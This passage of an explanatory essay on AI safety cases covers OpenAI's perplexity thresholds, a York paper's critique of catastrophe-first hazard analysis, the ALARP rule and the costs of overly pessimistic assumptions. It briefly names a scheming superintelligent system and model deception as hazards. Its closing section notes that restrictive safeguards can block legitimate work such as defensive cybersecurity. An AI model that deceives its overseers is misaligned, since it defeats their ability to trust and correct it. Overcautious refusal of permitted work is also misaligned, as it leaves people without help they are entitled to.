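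OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is easy to compute, and unlike a hacking test it doesn't run out of hard questions. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Better reasoning could therefore make a model more dangerous while it stayed below a perplexity threshold, so the other evaluations in the proposal would have to detect much of that danger. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, because the company calculated them on its internal code.

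### Whether AI safety cases start from the right hazards

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer helps only if the developer has to prove the right thing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by three University of York researchers, argues that most AI safety cases differ too much from those in established industries. One of its criticisms is that many writers on AI start with catastrophe, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and then look for capabilities that might cause it. Safety engineers identify hazards first, then judge how probable or severe the harm would be.

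They illustrate the difficulty with *goal misspecification*, which means training a system towards a goal that differs from what its developers want. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could do billions of dollars of damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. An engineer would record the fault as a hazard in either case and then assess how bad it could get. In the earlier pumping company example, recording only the most damaging scenarios would have hidden the ones that defeated the safeguards.

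It is reasonable to say that every safety case needs a limit and that developers can't investigate every small harm with the same care, but the limit should come after the search for hazards. An analyst can explain to a reviewer why they judged a listed hazard minor, but has no decision to explain if they never listed it.

Feakins and colleagues also object that developers often make their safety case at the end of development. Aircraft engineers call a plane safe because of decisions about its design, materials and operation, and the fact that it didn't crash in tests is only part of the evidence. Developers who call a model safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none are mistaking a lack of evidence of danger for proof of safety.

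This criticism applies to some of its targets more than others. Buhl and colleagues say that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's proposal for training runs also partly meets the objection. Feakins and colleagues' own worked example supports the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophe by considering only two hazardous events, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. It is only an illustration, but like the cases they criticise, it leaves open whether all the relevant hazards have been identified.

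### The cost of too much pessimism

A developer that must prove safety but knows little about the hazards can always make its assumptions more severe. One objection to AI safety cases is that overly severe assumptions block useful systems and hide which risks matter. Feakins and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, if an analyst treats human extinction as an infinite harm, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk of deployment infinite, and nobody may deploy anything.

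British safety law avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new monitor would cut the expected harm by $5 million a year, and regulators regard ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to buy the monitor only if it cost less than $50 million a year. The rule still depends on an estimate of the harm, the number AI analysts find hardest to supply, but it makes them compare the harm with the cost of preventing it.

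Pessimistic assumptions also compound. Suppose an analyst uses four independent factors and sets each at a value that reality would exceed only 1 time in 20. All four would be that bad together only 1 time in 160,000. The result may be a sound upper bound, but it is a poor guide to what is likely to happen. If the analyst is more pessimistic about some scenarios than others, the analyst may also rank them in the wrong order.

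| Scenario | Best estimate of average yearly loss | Allowance for uncertainty | Pessimistic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by many users | $30 million | 2 times | $60 million |
| Attack on a power grid | $3 million | 100 times | $300 million |

A developer that looked only at the last column would put its best people on the power grid, although it expects fraud to cost ten times as much. The large allowance for the grid mostly reflects ignorance, so the best response might be to study the grid attack before spending heavily to prevent it. The pessimistic figure is still useful for judging whether losses could exceed $200 million in a year, because the grid is the scenario in which they might. The analyst needs the pessimistic figure to decide whether the system passes and the best estimate to decide what to work on, and should show a reviewer both.

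Restrictions can also create risks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a hospital's engineers have to wait a month for a model that could find a flaw in their software, an attacker with a different model may find the flaw first. A developer that counts only the attacks its restrictions prevent will overstate how safe they are.
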